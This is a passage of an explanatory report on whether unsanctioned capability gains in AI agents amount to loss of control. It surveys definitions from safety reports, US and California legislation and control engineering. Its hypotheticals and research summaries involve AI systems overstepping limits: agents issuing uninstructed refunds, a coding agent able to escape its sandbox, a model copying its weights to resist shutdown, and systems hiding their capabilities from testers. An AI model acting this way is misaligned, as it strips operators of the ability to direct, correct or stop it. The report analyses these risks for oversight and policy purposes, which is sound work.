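# Unsanctioned Capability Gains in AI Systems: Whether They Count as Loss of Control and How They Are Identified

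## What do capability, sanction, persistence and loss of control mean?

An unsanctioned capability gain occurs when an AI system gains a lasting ability that the people responsible for it neither specified nor accepted after testing. This can happen in training, as when a model trained to write ordinary code turns out to be able to break into other people's software. It can also happen in use, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) writes a script that lets it do a job it could not do before, and keeps the script.

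People disagree about whether an unsanctioned capability gain is by itself a loss of control, and much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate conditions as one: people may not know what a system can do, the system may use an ability that nobody told it to use, and people may be unable to take the ability away. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

### Capability, behaviour, disposition and permission

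Suppose an email assistant sorts a small firm's inbox. It has the capability to empty the mailbox if it could do so when given a clear instruction and a connection to the mail server. Its behaviour over the past month, according to the log, was to file messages and delete none. Its disposition, which many researchers call "propensity", is how likely it is to start deleting messages without an instruction, for example because a full mailbox gets in the way of sorting. It has permission to delete messages if the mail server accepts a delete command from its account.

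The administrator can withdraw the assistant's permission to delete emails in a minute, but this doesn't change its ability to write the delete command. A log that shows no deletions is weak evidence about the assistant's capability, since nobody asked it to delete anything. The log is only somewhat better evidence about its disposition, because the mailbox may never have been full enough to give it a reason to delete.

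Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions matter a good deal. A model may fail with a careless prompt and succeed with a careful one, which is why testers put effort into elicitation: better prompts, suitable tools, sometimes extra training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a formal version. For a model M, questions q, prompts p and a scoring rule m, a capability is present when the average score clears a baseline τ,

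E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

and stays there when the tester rewords the questions and prompts slightly. One lucky answer therefore does not count. The verdict also depends on which prompts and which baseline the tester chose, so two competent testers can disagree about whether a model has an ability. The same paper separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire.

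*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. A system's propensities, or what it tends to do, are one reason the two can differ. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a system with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed in persuasion tasks, so its score partly reflects its propensities. That paper also argues that propensities are measured less well than capabilities, and that most existing indicators of them are simple averages of some bias or tendency.

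Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in the system's surroundings through which it can affect the world, and permissions are the authorisations to use them. The email assistant's connection to the server is an affordance, and its right to delete messages over that connection is a permission.

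### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this across an enormous body of text.

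Developers choose a model's training data and objective, but they don't write rules for translation or arithmetic. The model learns to translate because translating well lowers its penalty on training texts that contain translations.

In a second stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, or reward some outputs and penalise others. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model. Companies may also add separate filters outside the model. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that refused to answer politically sensitive questions. Its weights are publicly available, and outside groups retrained or edited them to reduce the refusals. The resulting models largely kept their other abilities.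 A model's refusal to do something is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the ability to do it.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and using the model does not change them. Suppose a clerk tells the email assistant on Monday that invoices from one supplier belong in a special folder. The assistant complies for the rest of that conversation because the correction is part of the text the model receives each time. In a new conversation on Tuesday, the model no longer receives the correction unless the product saved a note and inserted it again.

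A chatbot's information can be stored in the weights, in the current context or in whatever the product keeps outside the model. Two popular beliefs overlook this separation, and Lin treats both as mistakes: that a chatbot learns from its chats, and that it remembers nothing. A clerk who sees the right folder chosen on Tuesday may well conclude that the model has learned, when the change was to a line in a database. Conversations do reach the weights if a company collects its chat logs and trains a later model on them, but this happens through a separate training run.

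Fixed weights are common but not necessary. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents run on frozen models because continually updating them is costly and complex.

### Where an ability can reside

An AI system can gain capabilities while its model stays fixed, because the system also includes a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools and stored files. The scaffold can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, against 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without such tools. Gains can also build up after release. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

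*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this movement of abilities from the weights into the surrounding software. Adding credentials to its account gives five places to look for these abilities.

| Place | What it holds | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What training produced | Survive: the same file loads again |
| Current context | The instructions, conversation and documents now before the model | Lost, unless the scaffold saved a copy and reloads it |
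| Stored memory | Notes, user profiles, records of earlier attempts | Survives until someone or something deletes it |
| Saved tools and code | Scripts, written procedures, reusable "skills" | Survive on permanent storage; vanish with a temporary workspace |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys, access tokens | Survive if the system saved them, and work until they expire or someone revokes them |

Strictly speaking, credentials belong under permission, since a password doesn't make a model more skilled. The table includes them because they widen what a system can bring about and can outlast the session in which it obtained them. Even if a restart wipes the assistant's copy of a token, the mail server will still accept any other copy.

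Zhou and colleagues point out that a stored record helps only if the software retrieves it at the right moment, and that a system that fails to retrieve it behaves as though it had never stored it. An ability that depends on stored memory may therefore appear in one test and not in the next, even though nothing was deleted in between.

Surviving a restart is also different from resisting removal. A saved script survives a restart, but anyone who finds it can delete it. Abilities stored in the weights are harder to remove. Zhou and colleagues note that the information behind even a single fact is spread across billions of numbers, so correcting it requires retraining, direct editing of the weights or some other patch, each of which risks side effects on other abilities. Restoring an older copy of the weights also works if that copy lacks the ability.

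### Three meanings of persistence

The word "persistence" has at least three meanings in discussions of unsanctioned capability gains, and a reader who moves between papers can easily confuse them.

Persistence most plainly means that an ability remains after the session ends, the machine restarts or the context resets. The email assistant's saved note about invoices gives it a small ability of this kind.

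In computer security, persistence means that an intruder's malicious program remains on a machine and starts again after a reboot, for instance through a scheduled task. The program need not gain any new capabilities. Bengio and colleagues use the word in a related sense, for a system's capacity to keep operating despite attempts to shut it down. Their examples include a system copying its code and weights to new hardware. In at least one laboratory study, a model did this with files that the researchers had presented as its own.

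Stix and colleagues use "persistence" to describe harm, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the damage once an event has begun. They set it beside severity, which covers how many people the event affects and how badly. Harm can persist in this sense after the system is gone. For example, if the email assistant sends the firm's customer list to a stranger, the stranger still has the list after the assistant is switched off.

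The three can occur separately. For example, a model's skill at chess lasts as long as its weights do, even if the model has no foothold and harms no one. From here on, unqualified "persistence" means that an ability lasts.

### What "never sanctioned" can mean

To sanction a capability is to specify it in advance or to accept it after testing. Most capabilities of ordinary software are specified in advance. For example, someone asks for a delete button and a programmer writes one. But the training objective of a general-purpose model contains no list of abilities. Bengio and colleagues observe that such objectives capture only part of what developers intend, and that developers cannot always predict what behaviours training will produce. Their glossary defines "emergent capabilities" as those that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

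Given how training works, the share of a model's abilities that developers specify must be small, and they have to find out most of the rest by testing. Nobody can test every task a general model might perform, so some abilities are discovered only after release, when a user happens to ask for them.

It follows that "the designers never sanctioned this" covers at least three situations.

- **Forbidden.** The developers decided that the system should not have the ability, and it has it anyway. Some developers filter their training data to keep out knowledge about biological threats; a model that acquired the knowledge regardless would be a case.
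- **Unforeseen.** Nobody considered the ability, so nobody decided anything. The email assistant may be able to write passable Welsh verse.
- **Undocumented.** Somebody knew of the ability, and perhaps was content with it, but left no record.

If an AI system gains an ability its developers had forbidden, their decision failed to take effect. If they hadn't foreseen the ability, they had made no decision about it, and on reflection they might be alarmed, indifferent or pleased. An ability that the responsible person tested and accepted is sanctioned even without a record, but an outsider can't distinguish it from one the developers missed. It also matters who lacks the record, because developers keep many internal test results to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues note. An ability can therefore be familiar inside a company but unknown to its regulator.

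The word "gain" is similarly ambiguous. When testers report that a model can now do something, the model may have changed, or the testers may have found a prompt that brought out an ability it already had, in which case only people's knowledge of the model has grown.

### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control is a condition or event in which people cannot reliably direct, limit, correct or stop an AI system, though published definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes an active form from a passive one. In the active form, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, while in the passive form, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they have delegated decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to follow.

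The email assistant would take a small step towards active loss of control if it altered its own log to hide the deletions from the administrator. The loss would be passive if the log was accurate but the firm had stopped reading it. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for a January 2026 debate, notes that passive loss can also occur when people trust automated decisions too much or when competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee.

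Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for active loss of control: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that provides the access and opportunity. A new ability could meet the first condition, but the other two might still not hold. Passive loss of control may require no new ability. The firm that stopped reading its log, for example, could lose control of an assistant that had not changed since it was installed.

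*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. On its account, a misaligned system might still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. For example, an assistant inclined to empty the mailbox might still be under control if the server refuses every delete command.

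## Do published definitions of loss of control cover an unsanctioned capability?

Most published definitions of loss of control do not cover an ability that an AI system merely has. They require that people have lost some power over the system, that the system has done something, or that someone has been harmed. A few texts mention capability growth directly, but none makes it sufficient for loss of control.

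Small differences in wording can change the answer, so it helps to apply every definition to the same example. Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support agent that answers questions about orders and passes refund requests to staff. The software around the model saves notes on how staff settle each request. After some months the notes add up to a working procedure for issuing refunds, and the payment system happens to accept refund orders from the agent's account. Nobody asked for this ability, and nobody tested or approved it. The story can continue in four ways:

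- **A.** The agent never issues a refund, and staff can remove the ability by deleting the notes and blocking the account.
- **B.** The agent issues refunds without instruction, and staff can remove the ability.
- **C.** The agent never issues a refund, but staff cannot remove the ability. The procedure comes back each time they delete it, and they find no way to block it. They can still switch the whole agent off.
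- **D.** The agent issues refunds without instruction, nobody can stop it, and it causes grave harm.

### Definitions based on people's power over a system

No definition of loss of control has general support. Stix and colleagues compared those in the AI literature, then looked to other industries for help but found even less agreement. In the car industry the phrase can mean a vehicle swerving from the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal information. They focused mainly on two AI definitions that came from large consultations, one in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the other in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

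On their reading, loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* involves having no clear path to regaining control. They quote similar wording from the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, which describes advanced systems that "come to operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". The refund agent does not meet this description if staff can remove the ability, even if it has already issued refunds. The agent probably doesn't meet the description either if staff can't remove the ability but it still follows their instructions, because the system as a whole is still under control. The unstoppable agent does meet the description.

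The EU code, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as a systemic risk. It describes this as the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this description does not imply that the loss is irreversible. The code's definition is therefore broader than the *International AI Safety Report*'s, but how much broader depends on how "or" is read. If people must lose all three abilities, only the unstoppable refund agent qualifies. If losing any one is enough, the agent with the ability that staff can't remove may qualify too, since they have failed to modify it. The agent that issues refunds until someone deletes its notes may also qualify, because staff were not reliably directing it in the meantime.

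*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". The introduction gives a slightly different version, in which the operator can't prevent or constrain the outcomes or "revert the system to a previous safe state".

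The first version doesn't cover the refund ability that nobody uses and nobody can remove, because there is no bad outcome to revert and staff can prevent one by switching the agent off. The second version might cover it, because staff can't restore the agent to its state before it had the ability, and someone could fairly call that a failure to revert the system. Both versions also require the system to have diverged from its authorised constraints, and it isn't obvious that an agent does this by having an ability it never uses.

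Other definitions that Stix and colleagues collected combine a loss of power over the AI with danger. The definition from RAND, a research organisation, covers cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A 2025 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, describes general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control and "posing catastrophic and existential risks". A refund agent would meet either definition only if it did a great deal of damage.

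Some writers also set a minimum level of intelligence. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions limit loss of control to systems more intelligent than people, or to superintelligence, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Under the stricter definitions, an ordinary customer-support agent could never be out of control, even if it emptied the retailer's accounts and nobody could stop it. Those definitions therefore seem unhelpful to people who have to respond to incidents with present-day systems.

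### Definitions based on what a system does

In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that addresses the question in terms of what an AI system does. The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" (SI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs executive agencies to use that term in official communications, so it does not imply a superhuman system.

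According to a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these measures to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The agencies distinguish incidents caused by the AI system in this way from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information.

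Under this definition, an ability alone is not an incident, because nothing has happened. Issuing refunds without instruction does count, and the agencies' own examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The word "implicit" lets the definition cover many uses of unforeseen abilities that it would otherwise miss. The retailer never wrote a rule against the agent issuing refunds, because nobody expected it to be able to, but a design that passes every refund request to staff implies such a rule. The word "significant" is harder to apply. A hundred refunds would presumably be significant, but one small refund might not be.

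The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. They therefore exclude actions that result from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that the agent reads, and actions by a model with a deliberate backdoor. This separates attacks by outsiders from departures by the agent itself, but it means that uses of the same unsanctioned ability can be classified differently depending on who prompted them. If an honest customer asks a retailer's agent for a refund and the agent issues one, the refund is uninstructed because the customer is neither the operator nor an adversary, so it could count towards a control incident. The same refund does not count if a fraudster obtains it with a hidden command.

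The guidance also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If the agent prepared a refund order and an employee caught it before it went out, that would be a near-miss. The case is less clear if an employee only found the procedure in the agent's notes. The risk was foreseeable, since the payment system would have accepted the order, but an unused ability is hard to call an event.

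Senate bill S. 2938 has a much broader definition. U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any one of seven things:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators established;
3. alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
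4. operates "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators";
5. pursues goals that differ from the intended ones;
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
7. "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

An agent that issues even one refund without instruction has operated beyond its intended scope. The bill has no qualifier like the agencies' "significant", and only the last item mentions harm. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" implies that the first six items must also be harmful to humanity, but the text doesn't require that reading. Taken literally, the definition covers many ordinary malfunctions. For example, a chatbot that replies in French after its operator told it to use English has behaved contrary to its instructions.

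The definition is broad, but it does not cover an unused ability, because all seven items describe something the system does. Whether it covers an ability that staff can't remove could depend on why they can't remove it. The agent may be subverting oversight if it keeps restoring the refund procedure from a hidden copy, but not if the procedure keeps coming back because the engineers misunderstand their own software.

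The same bill lists "scheming behavior" as another kind of adverse AI incident, which includes deceiving designers or operators by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". An agent that pretended during testing that it could not issue refunds would count, even if it never issued one. The definition would not cover an agent whose testers never asked about refunds, although the retailer would know equally little about the agent's ability in both cases.

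### Definitions based on harm

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control of a frontier model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The statute does not define loss of control any further. An agent that nobody can stop and that bankrupts a retailer would therefore not meet this part of the law if nobody is hurt.

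It might still qualify through another part, which covers harm from a "catastrophic risk". A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have behaved in one of several specified ways, such as evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be theft if a person did it. It is hard to imagine refunds reaching that scale at one shop, but easier if thousands of shops use the same agent.

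A federal bill from July 2026 uses much of the same language but leaves out the condition about injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), known as the FRONTIER Act, lists "Loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident without further qualification. Its definitions section covers "property" and "model weight" but not loss of control. Its rule-making section requires the Commerce Department to set criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, but not for losing control of one.

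On paper, the federal bill is broader than California's law because a developer would have to report a loss of control even if it injured nobody. But each developer would have to choose its own definition of loss of control. A developer using the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* would report almost nothing, while one using the definition in S. 2938 would file reports every day.

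The House bill also counts "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, again without any condition about harm. The text does not specify who makes the modification, though its drafters were presumably thinking of thieves and saboteurs. If a model gained an ability by changing its own weights without permission, its developer might have to report this before the model had used the ability. The provision would not apply to the refund agent, whose ability is in its notes rather than its weights.

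Apollo Research offers a way to grade events by their consequences. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on their two scales of severity and persistence, and used economic impact as a stand-in for both. They arrived at three grades:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. These fall short of the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events.
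- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The scales run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, and Stix and colleagues caution that the boundaries between grades are not exact. The boundaries are also based on only twelve scenarios, most of which have never happened. Still, the grades help separate a nuisance from an emergency. An agent that issues refunds until someone deletes its notes is a Deviation. Whether that counts as loss of control is a matter of labelling, because Stix and colleagues call all three grades degrees of loss of control but leave the phrase out of the mildest grade's name.

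The taxonomy gives no grade to an unused ability, even one that nobody can remove, because the ability has done no harm. Persistence in this taxonomy refers to harm that people struggle to interrupt, not to the ability itself. The taxonomy also has no obvious category for harm that is grave and permanent but not maximal, such as the harm caused by the unstoppable refund agent. Nobody can contain that harm, so it goes beyond Bounded loss of control, but it falls far short of extinction, so it isn't Strict either.

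### Texts that mention capability growth

IST comes closest to naming an unsanctioned capability as a concern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from military intelligence, in which analysts decide in advance what to watch for (indicators) and document cases of it (indications). Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations), and model and behaviour drift.

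Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the phrase "unauthorized capability expansion" in their executive summary, as one example of self-preserving behaviour. That indicator consists of actions to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement, so it doesn't clearly cover a system that gains an ability for some other reason, such as the refund agent, which picked up its procedure from ordinary note-taking. The fuller description of the indicator later in the report omits the phrase, which suggests that they did not intend to give it much importance.

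They mention capability growth in two other places. Under drift, they describe recursive self-improvement as a future concern, in which systems modify their own architecture or training procedures, or gain capability through self-play beyond what people designed. They distinguish this from unauthorised acquisition of outside resources, such as network access and elevated permissions. In a thought experiment, they also distinguish losing control *to* AI, where people gradually give up decisions, from losing control *of* AI. The second includes a system that bypasses safety measures and develops capabilities for self-replication without authorisation. Capability growth is part of loss of control in this example, but it appears alongside several kinds of misconduct.

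An indicator is in any case only a behaviour that *could* signal progress towards loss of control. IST grades the evidence on a scale of warning levels:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
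| 3 | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns across deployments or uses |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Fundamental compromise of control mechanisms, ineffective corrective measures, harm at scale |

If a tester found the refund ability before release and counted it as an indication, the finding would be at level 1. One agent issuing uninstructed refunds in a live shop would be an isolated production incident, at level 2. An unused ability that nobody can remove is hard to place, because corrective measures have failed, as at level 5, but no harm has followed. The indicators and levels came from four closed-door expert discussions, interviews and two crisis simulations in 2025. They reflect informed opinion about what to watch, and nobody has yet shown that moving up a level predicts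 loss of control.

A much earlier definition includes growth in capabilities, but it covers weapons rather than AI in general. In 2018 China submitted a position paper to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, listing five basic characteristics of such weapons. One was "evolution", meaning that the device learns autonomously by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. Another was that nobody can terminate the device once it has started. China listed growth and the inability to stop a system as separate characteristics, and expected a weapon in this category to have both. If the evolution criterion applied to office software, the refund agent would meet it in all four cases, because it learned from its surroundings to do something nobody expected.

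One of the "red lines" in the International Dialogues on AI Safety's 2024 Beijing statement is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The words "be able to" mean that a system can breach this rule without actually copying or improving itself. The refund agent's breach, if there was one, therefore came before it learned anything about refunds, when it became able to extend its own abilities without anyone approving the additions. The retailer could reply that by approving the note-taking feature, it had approved whatever the agent learned from its notes. The red line does not settle whether such a general approval is enough.

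The definition of artificial superintelligence in S. 2938 includes a similar idea. One required characteristic is that the system may be able to change or improve its own functions without help, and might escape human control or oversight by doing so. This criterion concerns what a system could do, unlike the bill's seven-part definition of a loss-of-control scenario. To qualify, a system must also operate autonomously for long stretches and match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, or be easy to modify so that it does.

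The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 report that Stix and colleagues quote, is unusual in including capability in its definition of loss of control. It refers to a future system that "could become so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". In this definition, growing capability causes the escape, but loss of control still requires the escape itself. The EU code similarly names self-improvement as one possible source of loss of control without equating the two.

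### Verdicts on the refund agent

The table applies the definitions as they are worded. "Unclear" means that two careful readers could reasonably disagree.

| Text | A: unused, removable | B: used, removable | C: unused, not removable | D: unstoppable, grave harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | No | No | Probably no | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
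| IST's definition | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| US agencies' control incident | No; near-miss unclear | Yes, if significant | No; near-miss unclear | Yes |
| Senate bill S. 2938 | No | Yes | No, unless the agent subverts oversight | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Only with death or injury, or a catastrophic loss |
| FRONTIER Act (term undefined) | Probably no | Unclear | Unclear | Probably yes |
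| Apollo's grades | No grade | Deviation | No grade | Unclear: between Bounded and Strict |
| IST's "capability expansion" indicator | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the agent resists shutdown |
| China's "evolution" criterion, by analogy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing red line on self-improvement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Definitions based on people's power are hardest to apply to the ability that nobody uses and nobody can remove. They seem meant for whole systems, which people either control or don't, and they don't specify what follows if people keep control of a system but lose control of one of its abilities. This may not matter much for the refund agent, since the retailer can switch it off and buy another. It would matter more if the ability were dangerous and the system too important to switch off.

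The entries for China's criterion and the Beijing red line are the same in every column because neither text mentions use or removal. Both could therefore apply to a capability as soon as it appears. Neither was offered as a definition of loss of control, so anyone who cites them to show that an unsanctioned capability is a loss of control needs a further argument.

Whether a definition applies also depends on how the system gained the ability. If the agent had taken an administrator's password to get access to refunds, that would be an uninstructed action that compromised a security measure, so the US agencies' definition could apply before the agent issued any refunds. Investigators therefore need to know how a system gained an ability as well as whether it has used it.

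### What the law requires when a case qualifies

The incident-reporting rules require nothing for most versions of the refund agent. The duties they do impose fall mainly on the company that developed the underlying model, so the retailer may have none even in the worst case.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours.

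Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, whether or not they meet a definition of "loss of control". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice sets deadlines for an initial report, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property.

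The case of the unstoppable refund agent could therefore be reportable in Europe for financial damage well below California's $1 billion threshold. If an agent issues a few hundred unwanted refunds before someone deletes its notes, the incident would probably not be reportable in either place, although it is a control incident under the US agencies' definition.

The agencies' guidance creates no new legal duties. The Vanguard USA describes its main audience as organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. It asks them to meet their existing legal obligations and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses. The lawyers in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires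 and litigation. These lawyers advise on such matters, but their prediction is plausible because no other US government text defines the term in comparable detail for working engineers.

Neither federal bill is law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely loss-of-control scenarios are for a given system. Developers who refused to take part could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require developers to report loss-of-control scenarios, which makes its broad definition less troubling. A tester can sensibly record small departures from instructions that nobody would want to report as emergencies.

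Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of mid-September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

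As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count separately. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If that happened, the undefined phrase in the federal bill could replace California's narrower one.

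The bill addresses unused capabilities through assessment rather than incident reporting. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether each model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", and regularly send the Commerce Department summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An ability to break into power stations might pose such a risk, but an ability to issue refunds would not. The bill also prohibits developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in their published reports on models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tested competently but missed an ability would therefore not break this rule by omitting it.

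## Is control lost when designers do not know what a system can do?

Engineers who study accidents often date the loss of control earlier than lawmakers do. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, left port believing that the car deck doors were shut. To a safety engineer, control over the ship was already inadequate then, before any water came in. If the same reasoning holds for AI, an ability that designers don't know about weakens their control from the day it appears, whether or not the system ever uses it.

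Suppose a software company runs a coding agent in a sandbox, an environment that isolates programs from everything outside it. The agent has become able to break out, but it has never tried, and nobody at the company knows it could.

### What a controller needs

The argument that the company's control is already weaker draws on *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), in which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson sets out an accident model called STAMP. Older models trace an accident back through a chain of failures. In STAMP, safety depends on enforcing constraints, such as keeping a ferry's doors closed at sea, and accidents result from inadequate enforcement. Control is therefore already poor by the time an accident happens.

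Leveson lists four conditions for controlling a process, whether the controller is a person, a computer or an organisation. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about safety management in nuclear power, give a very similar list and call all four conditions necessary.

| Condition | What the controller needs | The company and its coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Something to maintain or prevent | Intact: the company still wants the agent to stay inside |
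| Action | A means of changing the state of the process | Mostly intact: staff can stop the agent, but the sandbox no longer confines it |
| Model | An adequate picture of the process | Wrong: staff believe that the agent can't get out |
| Observability | A way to find out the state of the process | Partly intact: logs might show an escape, but nobody has tested for the ability |

When designers do not know what a system can do, the main problem is that their model of it is wrong. Leveson attributes many accidents to a controller that had the wrong model of the process. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had working engines and a sensible goal, but its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the descent engines while it was still in the air.

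Poor observation can keep people from correcting a wrong model of a system. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators ordered a valve to move and an indicator appeared to confirm that it had, but the indicator showed only what had happened to the valve's power supply. A log with no escapes can similarly mislead the company about the agent's capability, because it records only the agent's behaviour.

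A model of a system can also go out of date. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that traditional hazard analysis succeeded mostly with systems that do not learn, adapt or develop new capabilities. An engineer who understood such a system would still understand it months later if nobody had rebuilt it, but that isn't a safe assumption about an agent that saves its own notes and code.

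No controller has a complete model of the system it controls, so a gap in the company's knowledge is not necessarily a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model must capture the features necessary for control. A thermostat needs the temperature of a room but not the colour of its walls. Ignorance of an ability therefore counts as a loss of control only if the company needs to know about that ability to keep its constraints in force. The ability to break out of the sandbox clearly meets this condition.

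The argument also covers only *unknown* abilities. If testers had found the escape ability and managers had refused to accept it, the ability would still be unsanctioned, but the company would have a correct model of the system and would know that its sandbox was inadequate.

### Control that survives ignorance

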